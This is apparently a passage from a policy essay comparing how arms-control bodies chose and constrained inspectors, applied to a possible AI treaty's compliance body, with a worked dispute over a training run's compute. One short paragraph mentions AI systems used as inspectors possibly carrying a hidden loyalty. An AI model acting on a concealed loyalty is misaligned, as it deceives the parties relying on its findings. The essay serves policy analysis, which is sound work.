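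Members could see only what governments agreed to share. Under the first design, stations would routinely report basic measurements of every signal, such as its arrival time and strength, and would send the full recording only on request. Until the mid-1980s the Soviet Union and its allies preferred to move in small steps. In July 1986, after Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power, the Soviet ambassador suggested much wider use of full digital recordings. The change of leadership in Moscow produced this shift after ten years of meetings had failed to do so.

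The meetings still mattered, because they produced work that negotiators could use when politics changed. The experts ran worldwide trials of the system in 1984 and 1991 and began a third in 1995. Negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty drew heavily on this work, and the UN General Assembly adopted the treaty in 1996 by 158 votes to 3. The treaty has not entered into force, because some of the 44 named countries that must ratify it have not done so, but its monitoring network detected all six North Korean nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

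VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017) credits the group with keeping the idea of a test ban alive when governments had little interest in one. Ola Dahlman, the group's second Swedish chairman, thought that its long mandate and formal link to the conference had encouraged governments to pay for stations and trials. Much of this history comes from participants, who are naturally fond of it, but the treaty supports their account of the technical design.

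The group never had to decide whether anyone had cheated, and the treaty does not give that job to its technical staff either. The network supplies the data, and each state judges for itself whether an event was a nuclear test. Ringdal and colleagues point out that states therefore need to maintain their own experts. This arrangement lets rivals share instruments without having to agree on what the data show, although a small country with no seismologists has to rely on someone else's judgment.

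### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil let each other's specialists into their nuclear plants. Both had developed uranium enrichment without full international inspection, and enrichment can produce fuel for reactors or material for bombs. In 1991 they created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, or ABACC, to check that neither diverted nuclear material to weapons.

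In the Institute for Science and International Security's *Afternoon Session*, a participant in the design recalls a simpler original plan, in which Brazil's nuclear commission would inspect Argentina and Argentina's would inspect Brazil. The countries exchanged lists of facilities and materials in January 1991 and began trial inspections before they signed the agreement that July. Under the joint agency, ABACC, inspectors still come from the two national authorities, but they answer to ABACC during an inspection.

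To keep the results impartial, ABACC has Brazilians inspect Argentine facilities and Argentines inspect Brazilian ones. Before a visit, inspectors go to the agency for a briefing and collect their equipment and metal seals. The plant's operator accompanies them throughout the visit. Afterwards, the inspectors write a report, return the equipment and enter their data in a shared database.

Inspectors from a rival state have good reason to look carefully and usually know the technology. They also have a reason to be fair, because the other side's inspectors will soon be visiting plants in their own country. Even with reciprocal inspections, states still worry about revealing secrets. In 2004 Brazil refused to let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks nuclear materials worldwide, see its enrichment centrifuges in full. Brazil and the IAEA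 settled on a procedure that let inspectors account for the uranium without a full view of the machines.

Each country appoints two of the four members of ABACC's governing commission, so neither can outvote the other. That could produce deadlock if one accused the other of cheating, but no public dispute of this kind has occurred. The two governments were already improving their relations when they created the agency, so its success is weaker evidence about states still preparing for war with each other.

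Cross-inspection helps protect Argentina and Brazil from each other, but it cannot reassure Chile or any other state that the two are not covering for each other. To address this, the IAEA applies safeguards alongside ABACC under a four-party agreement and draws its own conclusions rather than adopting ABACC's. To avoid duplicating work, the two agencies coordinate visits, audit accounts together using software that ABACC developed, and train some inspectors jointly. The arrangement is still active. ABACC (2026) reported that the agreement's liaison committee held its 24th meeting in Rio de Janeiro on 3 November 2026, a few days after ten new Argentine inspectors had finished a course in Buenos Aires.

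### A state's right to refuse an inspector

IAEA inspectors are international staff who may not take instructions from any government. But under its standard safeguards agreement, the agency must obtain a state's consent before assigning an inspector there. The state can refuse a proposed inspector, or withdraw its consent later, without proving a conflict of interest. The agency then has to propose someone else. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the director general can refer the matter to the agency's 35-country Board of Governors.

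Governments insisted on the right to refuse individual inspectors partly to keep out people they suspected of spying. This right reverses the usual logic of recusal, because the party under review decides who is too close to a rival. A single refusal rarely does much harm, but a series can remove the inspectors who know a country's programme best.

In September 2023, Iran withdrew its consent for several International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said they made up about a third of the core group of the most experienced inspectors assigned to Iran and included enrichment experts. He accepted that the safeguards agreement formally allowed the step but called it disproportionate and unprecedented. Iranian officials linked it to pressure from the United States, Britain, France and Germany at the agency's board, and said the inspectors came from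 the three European countries.

Iran could exclude these inspectors because of their governments' conduct, even though they were not supposed to represent those governments. It did not have to show that they had misused information or reported anything false. In November 2024 Iran agreed to consider four additional experienced inspectors, but it did not accept them.

The dispute over individual inspectors soon gave way to a larger one over whether the IAEA could inspect Iran's nuclear sites at all. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency and the remaining inspectors left. Some later returned to undamaged facilities, but by November 2025 the IAEA had still not regained access to the bombed enrichment plants.

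The Chemical Weapons Convention limits the right to refuse inspectors more sensibly. A country can reject a proposed inspector in advance, but once notified of an inspection, it cannot remove anyone from the team, even if they find something awkward during the visit. An additional limit on how many specialists a state may reject each year would address rejections like Iran's.

### Borrowed experts and UN staff in Iraq

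After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council created a commission, UNSCOM, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Few people outside governments knew how to recognise a disguised weapons plant. UNSCOM therefore relied largely on specialists whom governments lent to it and continued to pay. They formally worked for the UN, but their careers were in their home countries, often in defence ministries or weapons laboratories.

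This quickly gave the commission considerable expertise. Its inspectors supervised the destruction of large stocks of chemical weapons, and by asking about imported growth media for bacteria, they helped force Iraq to admit in 1995 that it had made biological weapons. Governments also supplied aerial photographs and intelligence that the UN could not have collected itself.

Iraq had long accused UNSCOM's inspectors of spying. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications for its own purposes. Defenders of the commission argued that Iraq was hiding weapons and that listening to its security services was a legitimate way to find them. But information collected to locate missiles could also help someone choose bombing targets. The inspectors had left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes,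 and Iraq would not let UNSCOM return.

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC. The new commission's experts had to be UN employees, recruited from as many regions as possible and barred from taking instructions from governments. Iraqi oil sales under UN control funded the commission, so it did not need governments to pay its staff. Its chairman, Hans Blix, still accepted intelligence from governments but did not want the inspectors to provide any in return.

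Employing inspectors through the UN addressed a real abuse, and UNMOVIC could still hire people who had gained their expertise in national programmes. It returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months. It found no stockpiles of banned weapons, though it could not account for everything Iraq had once possessed. The United States and Britain still invaded in March 2003. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. UN employment had removed one reason to distrust the inspectors, but governments could still choose to believe their own intelligence services instead.

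### Who should investigate in Syria

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, began investigating reported attacks in Syria in 2014, with teams chosen by its management. Russia, Syria's ally, complained that the teams lacked geographical balance and that British citizens led them. After a nerve agent killed dozens of people at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, Russia also objected that investigators had not visited the site and depended on samples and witnesses from opposition-held areas.

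Russia and Iran proposed a new investigation that would include experts from other countries. Western governments replied that a competent investigation was already under way, and that Syria's allies wanted to delay or discredit it. OPCW officials defended their inspectors as international staff chosen for their skills, and said the site was too dangerous to visit. The OPCW's executive council rejected the proposal.

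Russia had a fair point about appearances. When rival blocs disagree about who used a weapon, it is unwise for nationals of one bloc to lead both investigating teams, however professional they are. Russia's complaint about evidence also deserved an answer, since investigators can be surer where samples came from if they collect them themselves. But adding Russian or Iranian experts would have given places to governments fighting on Syria's side. It would have been better to choose leaders from less involved countries and split the samples between several laboratories.

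In October 2017, a joint UN and OPCW team blamed the Syrian government for the chemical attack on Khan Shaykhun. Russia rejected the finding and vetoed the team's renewal in the Security Council. In 2018, the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention voted to let the OPCW itself identify those responsible for attacks in Syria, where no single country could veto the work. Russia and the Syrian government also rejected the OPCW's conclusions. Syria's relations with the OPCW improved only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024 and the new authorities invited the organisation's inspectors in.

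### What rivals add and what they cost

| Case | Who chose the experts | Who could block the work | Did governments accept the findings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference of Experts | Governments | Either side | Yes, until new data arrived |
| Group of Scientific Experts | Governments | Any member state | Yes, as the basis of a monitoring system |
| ABACC | Argentina and Brazil | Either country | Yes, with no serious test so far |
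| IAEA in Iran | The IAEA, with Iran's consent | Iran, by refusing people or access | Disputed |
| UNSCOM | UNSCOM, mostly from people governments lent | Iraq, by refusing access | Disputed |
| UNMOVIC | The UN | Iraq, by refusing access | Not by the governments that invaded |
| OPCW in Syria | The OPCW | Syria, by refusing access | Not by Syria or Russia until 2024 |

Experts from rival states sometimes have knowledge that nobody else has, but this is their easiest contribution to replace. UNMOVIC, for example, hired former national specialists as UN staff. Mutual checking is harder to replace, because an Argentine inspector in a Brazilian plant, or a foreign controller with her own seals on a seismograph, will look for tricks that a friendly colleague might not imagine.

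The benefit negotiators tend to count on most is acceptance at home, but the evidence for it is mixed. American scientists helped write the 1958 report, yet the physicist Edward Teller and other American critics called it a Soviet propaganda victory. Including a country's own experts gives its government someone to trust, but the government's domestic opponents may still distrust them.

Some information leaks even when everyone behaves well. In 1958 Scoville noticed that the Soviet delegation strongly favoured putting all four detection methods at every station, and inferred that this was probably how its own network worked. Deliberate spying can lead to inspectors losing access altogether, as the UNSCOM case shows. Having an international body employ the experts reduces both risks, as does limiting what inspectors may see and carry away. Brazil's covered centrifuges are a reasonable model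 where inspectors can establish what they need without a full view.

The risk of deadlock depends less on whether experts from rival states take part than on what they can block by disagreeing. The Group of Scientific Experts could work by consensus because a delay hurt nobody in particular. The three-man council would have let a government suspected of testing block any investigation. The Soviet plan of 1958 had a better rule for the control posts, under which a chief controller could put his objections in the report but could not stop it from going to the commission.

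## Who would sit on an AI treaty's compliance body

No AI treaty has a compliance committee, because no multilateral treaty devoted to AI is in force yet. The closest is the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union. The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, and takes effect at least three months after the fifth. In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan, but only one ratification, the European Union's, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May. The convention therefore cannot bind anyone before February 2027.

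Under the convention, governments would review each other. The conference of the parties consists of state representatives, who receive each party's report, make recommendations and help to settle disputes. The convention requires independence, impartiality and expertise only of the domestic bodies that each party sets up to oversee its own compliance. The conference could perhaps create a committee of individuals later, since it writes its own rules of procedure.

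Such a committee would have little say over the most powerful AI. The convention excludes national defence and lets parties exempt activities that protect national security. It also mostly leaves out research on systems that nobody can use yet, so it would not usually cover a company training a large new model. China took no part in the drafting and could join only by invitation. An invitation requires the unanimous consent of the parties, so the United States could block China, its main rival, if it ratified.

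### Scientific panels at the UN and the EU

The UN and the EU each have a panel of AI experts. The panels' membership rules give some idea of what governments will accept for a compliance body, though neither panel judges whether states comply with anything.

The UN General Assembly (2025) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence to assess existing research, but barred it from dealing with military AI. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years, with balanced geographic representation. No more than two can share a nationality or an affiliation, and all must disclose conflicts of interest.

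UN staff had far more choice than a treaty conference that receives one name per seat. More than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel, or about 65 for each place, according to Guterres in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Three UN bodies reviewed them before the General Assembly made the appointments in February 2026. With so many candidates, UN staff could make sure the panel covered the necessary fields.

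Governments created the UN's scientific panel by consensus, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, but they still disagreed about who should sit on it. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert nominated by Russia. The panel only summarises research. Governments would presumably object more strongly to a rival's nominee on a compliance body, who could find them in breach.

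The EU's panel advises the European Commission on general-purpose AI models and can warn it about serious risks. Article 68 of the EU's AI Act requires members to be independent of every AI provider, take no instructions and publish a declaration of interests. The UN is less strict about its own panel's company ties. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, lists the private sector among its members' backgrounds. The difference makes sense, because the EU panel helps to supervise companies. A treaty body would judge states, but much of its evidence would come from companies' computers, so the EU's rule is the closer model.

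### Two draft treaties

Two published drafts describe a detailed treaty to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at every mental task. Both involve people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. No government has proposed a detailed treaty of this kind.

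*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its introduction calls it an illustrative example and admits to limited knowledge of international law. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) shares much of the draft's wording. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist.

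Both drafts limit the computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP (arithmetic operations). They ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ under supervision, and do not restrict smaller runs. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips must be in a facility that inspectors can monitor. At half their peak speed, 16 of these chips would take about 15 days to reach the lower threshold and four years to reach the upper one. The limits are strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the upper limit.

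In both drafts, a technical body collects the evidence, and an Executive Council of governments decides whether a party has broken the rules and how to respond. Neither draft provides for a committee whose members serve in a personal capacity.

The council in the book draft has 15 seats. Five go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France), and ten go to states that the parties elect for two-year terms, taking geography into account. The council in the draft by Scher and colleagues starts with only the United States and China but can admit others.

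Both drafts also ask every party for a representative in the division that decides which AI research to ban. This is a strange choice, because deciding whether a new training method brings superintelligence closer is one of the most technical judgements in either treaty, and the division could have well over a hundred members.

### Who can block what

The table assumes that every member of the 15-seat council attends and votes.

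| Decision | Book draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting a suspected site at short notice | Eight council members | The United States or China |
| Choosing the inspectors | The inspected state or the state that asked | The inspected state or the state that asked |
| Allowing a supervised training run | The technical body | The technical body, or an American or Chinese inspector |
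| Finding a violation | Eight council members | The United States or China |
| Making an emergency change to a threshold last beyond 30 days | Eight council members | The United States or China |

No government has a formal veto on the 15-seat council. Short-notice inspections, which both drafts call challenge inspections, need the support of eight members, a majority of the council. But the council also needs a quorum of ten, two-thirds of its members, so six can stop a vote by staying away. The five permanent members would need one elected member to join them, because the other ten members could form a quorum without them.

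The inspected state can still block or weaken the inspection when the agency picks a team, because both that state and the state that requested the inspection must approve every inspector. Norland could therefore lose the council vote by 14 to 1 and then approve no inspectors, or only ones unlikely to find anything.

Both drafts provide for lists of approved inspectors, which are necessary because a state must open a suspected site within 24 hours, but neither sets a minimum length for the lists. The treaty could require each party to keep, say, 50 names on its list at all times, including some from rival states, and to lose its right to object if it fell short. A party could still exclude a suspected spy. Neither draft specifies who approves the team on the accusing side when the technical body's own analysis prompted the inspection.

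The draft by Scher and colleagues requires consensus for nearly everything the council initiates. If American intelligence agencies suspected a hidden Chinese data centre, China could veto the inspection, reject the inspectors, or later veto any finding. The United States could do the same. In practice, the council could only make findings against other countries. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, suggests that the council may serve as a neutral arbitrator in disputes, but it could hardly do so in a dispute between its only two members. Adding members would not help, because each new one would also get a veto.

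The two governments have even more power over supervised training runs. An American and a Chinese inspector must both be present at the facility and approve a run in writing before it starts, and either can refuse or demand changes. This applies to every party, so a Brazilian university would need both signatures. The article sets no deadline and provides no appeal.

Under the book draft, by contrast, a run can go ahead if the technical body has not replied within 30 days. The body can extend the period as often as it likes, but the party can appeal against excessive delay. The November version rests on the view that one dangerous run is far worse than many late ones, and if that is right, it makes sense for a run to wait until the body replies. But an inspector who does not have to give reasons could also hold up a harmless model because of a dispute over tariffs.

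One serious argument for the vetoes is that neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to let 13 other governments decide whether foreigners may enter its most sensitive data centres, and a treaty without either of them would achieve little. Another is that the November draft does not rely on its council to catch cheats. Washington and Beijing each run their own verification with satellites and intelligence agencies, and the technical body must give both of them all its information, unfiltered.

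The aftermath of a deadlock is more worrying, because the draft allows a party with credible evidence of a violation to take "protective actions", including military strikes on data centres as a last resort. The council reviews these actions afterwards, but the state that acted could veto any criticism if it held one of the seats. A government that could not get a finding through the council would therefore still have a legal argument for using force.

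### The argument for rivals' experts

The November draft requires both signatures, on the assumption that an AI treaty needs experts from rival states. The argument is that findings depend on technical judgement, only a few states and companies have the skill to make such judgements, and a rival state will not trust a finding its own experts could not check.

Some findings need little technical judgement, such as whether a chip register arrived on time or whether it matches an inspector's count. Determining what the chips are doing is much harder. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) doubt that power consumption alone would distinguish training from ordinary use if a well-resourced state wanted to hide the training. They also say the science of testing models for dangerous abilities is still in its early stages.

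The treaty's limits on computation also need expert review. According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and 1.1 × 10²³ after two to hold the permitted level of ability constant. Someone has to judge whether the trend is continuing, and a government whose companies are just under the limit will have an interest in the answer.

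The skill to build leading models is concentrated. The same paper counts 2,708 people credited on six such models. American companies made three of the models, which account for 2,164 of the names, or 80 per cent, and Chinese companies made the other three. The paper also cites an Amazon research head who would trust fewer than 150 people with the budget for a frontier model.

But these figures describe who can build a leading model, and checking one is usually easier, just as a tax inspector can audit a company without being able to run it. Around 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, by the paper's estimate, and many of them could probably follow a training log. A Canadian or Korean engineer may be good enough for most cases, but someone who has run a similar cluster has a real advantage in detecting concealment by people who know the hardware intimately.

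The claim about trust matters most and is the hardest to assess. Scher and colleagues expect both governments to insist on verification based on their own analysis, and the history of arms control partly supports this. But in 1959 American and Soviet scientists studied the same seismic data and still disagreed, so letting a rival's experts check the evidence may be necessary for trust but not sufficient.

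If Westmark will believe only what its own experts can check, it needs access to the evidence, but not a vote on the finding, much less a veto. States that use the nuclear test-ban network get the same data and analyse it at home. An AI treaty could do the same if the evidence could safely leave the site where it is held, which is the main difficulty.

### What an inspector might take home

Argentine inspectors can account for uranium in a Brazilian plant without learning how to build its centrifuges, but an AI inspector may have to look at what the inspected party wants to keep secret. To confirm that a training run uses only permitted methods, the two inspectors in the November draft must examine the training code, and the party must also give the technical body's staff supervised access to the data. The draft forbids inspectors to remove storage devices or data, but it can't prevent a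 good engineer from remembering a clever idea.

The draft limits the damage by restricting supervised runs to techniques on an approved list, so rival inspectors should already know the main methods. They could still learn how a company combines them and what data it uses. The risk would be much greater under a treaty that let leading companies keep advancing and only required checks on their safety precautions. Military facilities pose a harder problem still, because a model's purpose may be secret as well as its design.

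AI companies already let some outsiders examine their models. METR, a non-profit evaluator, has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Apollo Research, another evaluator, has tested OpenAI models before their release.

These tests weaken the objection that no company could ever give outsiders access to an unreleased model, although testing a model reveals much less than reading its training code. They are weaker evidence that a state would accept inspectors from a rival, because the companies agreed to work with these evaluators, while a state under inspection might have to accept people it would never have invited.

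A state under inspection would also want to keep its secrets out of the inspectors' report. If the state controlled the redactions, it could remove key evidence by calling it a trade secret. A treaty could let inspectors give the full report to the few people judging the case and publish only a redacted version. Someone other than the accused state should then settle disputes about what to remove. The treaty would also have to define carefully where inspectors may go, because inspectors allowed into only one building could not trace a cable into the next.

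AI systems might eventually do some of the inspecting. Scher and Thiergart discuss a system, trusted by both sides, that could examine a model and reveal only the answer to an agreed question. Operators could erase the system afterwards, which they could not do with an engineer's memory. But experts from both sides would first have to confirm that nobody had built a hidden loyalty into it, and the technology for checking that is not ready.

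### Experts with company ties

In most treaty bodies, the concern about independence is members who work for governments. In an AI body, members who work for AI companies, own their shares or hope to return to them would also be a concern. Under the Stockholm Convention's definition, an employer's interest is enough to create a conflict, and a position in an interested company still counts for four years after it ends. Applying this definition to an AI body would exclude many of the people who know most about large training runs.

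A member's commercial interests can also conflict with her national ones. Suppose an engineer on leave from an American AI company has to judge a training run by its main American competitor. She may want to protect her country's industry, but her shares in her company may gain value if the competitor has to stop. If the run is Chinese, both interests give her a reason to find a breach. A rule that only barred members from their own countries' cases would still let her judge the Chinese run.

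The articles on councils and inspections in both drafts contain no rule on conflicts of interest. An AI treaty would need one covering shares, recent employers and promised jobs, for both inspectors and the people who judge their reports. The treaty could provide members with a full salary, require them to sell their shares and bar them from joining an affected company for a few years. That would be expensive, because leading AI researchers earn far more than international officials.

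A ban on advanced research would put many AI researchers out of work, and some of them might become inspectors under the treaty. Scher and colleagues point to a centre founded in 1994 that kept Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful employment. Former AI researchers would know where to look for violations, but some might hope the treaty failed so they could return to their old careers.

Evaluation groups such as METR could also supply members who do not build commercial models, but these groups depend on companies for access to the models they evaluate. METR has evaluated models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any of its staff who joined a treaty body would have to disclose ties to two competitors. Company engineers could still answer the body's specific questions in writing, as long as they took no part in the finding.

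### A disputed training run

Suppose Norland and Westmark are now rival AI powers that have both joined a treaty banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Norland declares a 25-day run on 1,000 H100 chips. At peak speed the chips could have performed 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, but chips sit idle much of the time while data reaches them. Norland reports that they averaged 40 per cent of peak, which makes the total about 8.5 × 10²³ operations and puts the run within the limit.

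Nobody disputes the number of chips or the dates, so Norland broke the treaty if its chips averaged more than 47 per cent utilisation. Westmark's analysts have estimated the site's power consumption from satellite images and think the average was 55 per cent. That would make about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, a clear breach.

Under the book draft, Westmark would need eight votes to get an inspection, and Norland would have to approve the inspection team. Fifteen governments would then vote on how efficiently a thousand chips had been working, and most would probably follow their allies or the technical staff. Under the November draft, if Norland and Westmark held the two seats, Westmark's inspector would have approved the run in advance, which might have prevented the argument. But if the argument arose afterwards, Norland could block both the inspection and the finding.

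The compliance body could include neutral experts, such as engineers from states outside the rivalry. Norland would have less reason to fear for its secrets if they studied its records. However, fewer of them will have run a cluster like this one, so they might miss signs of cheating. They also may not be entirely neutral if their universities rent chips from one side. They seem better suited to judging evidence than to searching for it.

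**Paired inspectors.** Two engineers, one from each country, could visit the site together. They would probably agree on almost everything within a day or two, leaving only the percentage in dispute. Narrowing the dispute that far would be useful even if they couldn't settle it, and their report should go forward with each engineer's reasons. As in Argentina and Brazil's system, Norland's engineers would visit Westmark's data centres in return. A country with no large data centres would lack the leverage over its inspectors that these return visits provide.

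The treaty could give fact-finding and judging to different groups. The inspectors could report that the true figure lay between 40 and 55 per cent, and the judges could decide what followed from that. The judges would not need to be chip specialists, but they would need a rule for handling uncertainty. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which a data centre keeps a record of all its chips' work and shows that too little unexplained time remains for a violation. If the treaty similarly required Norland to prove its compliance, Norland would lose unless it could prove a figure below 47 per cent. If Westmark had to prove a violation, Norland would win. With evidence this evenly balanced, the outcome would depend more on this rule than on the judges' nationality.

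**Parallel national verification.** Westmark could use its own agencies to reach a conclusion it trusted, without anyone's permission. That conclusion would not persuade Norland, and other governments would have to choose between two estimates from interested parties. National verification is therefore a good safeguard in case the committee is captured or deadlocked, but a poor substitute for a working committee. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about intelligence work, which states can do alone but others find hard to verify.

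Both sides could repeat the checks on Norland's training run. Norland's engineers would have saved snapshots of the model throughout training. After Norland handed over its complete log, Westmark would pick short stretches of the run at random. A separate cluster, which both countries had examined and guarded, would start from one snapshot, repeat the declared work and check whether the result matched the next snapshot. If Norland had falsified 5 per cent of the stretches and repeating a false one always exposed it, 60 repeats would have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one.

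Repeating the declared work on the same kind of chip would also show how fast it runs and how much power it uses. Engineers could compare these measurements with power meter readings from Norland's site. If the declared work explained all the electricity used, Westmark's estimate would look wrong. If much of the electricity remained unexplained, Norland would have to explain what else the chips had been doing.

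This would let measurement settle most of the dispute, but the tools are not ready. Drawing on 18 expert interviews, Baker and colleagues identified six largely independent ways to verify AI rules. Three rely on technology in or around the chips, and a determined state could probably get round these until much more research is done. The unsolved problems include detecting code designed to fool a repeat test and predicting how much power a given task should use, which is what Norland and Westmark disagree about. The shared clusters have not been built either. The other three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence) and could start sooner, although their effectiveness is uncertain. Repeating a declared run also cannot detect a second data centre that Norland has kept secret.

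Experts from rival countries would be most useful before any dispute began. Engineers from both countries would have to take the meters apart, inspect the shared cluster and agree on how to interpret the results. They could do this without seeing anyone's latest model. The Group of Scientific Experts did similar early work when it figured out how to share seismic data long before there was a treaty. If the engineers disagreed at that stage, they would delay the equipment but would not protect a suspected violator.

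Some cases would remain unclear even with good equipment. If the repeat test showed Norland's chips running at 46 per cent of peak, plus or minus two points, engineers from both countries might agree on the result and still not know whether Norland had exceeded the limit. The judges would then have to apply the treaty's burden of proof.
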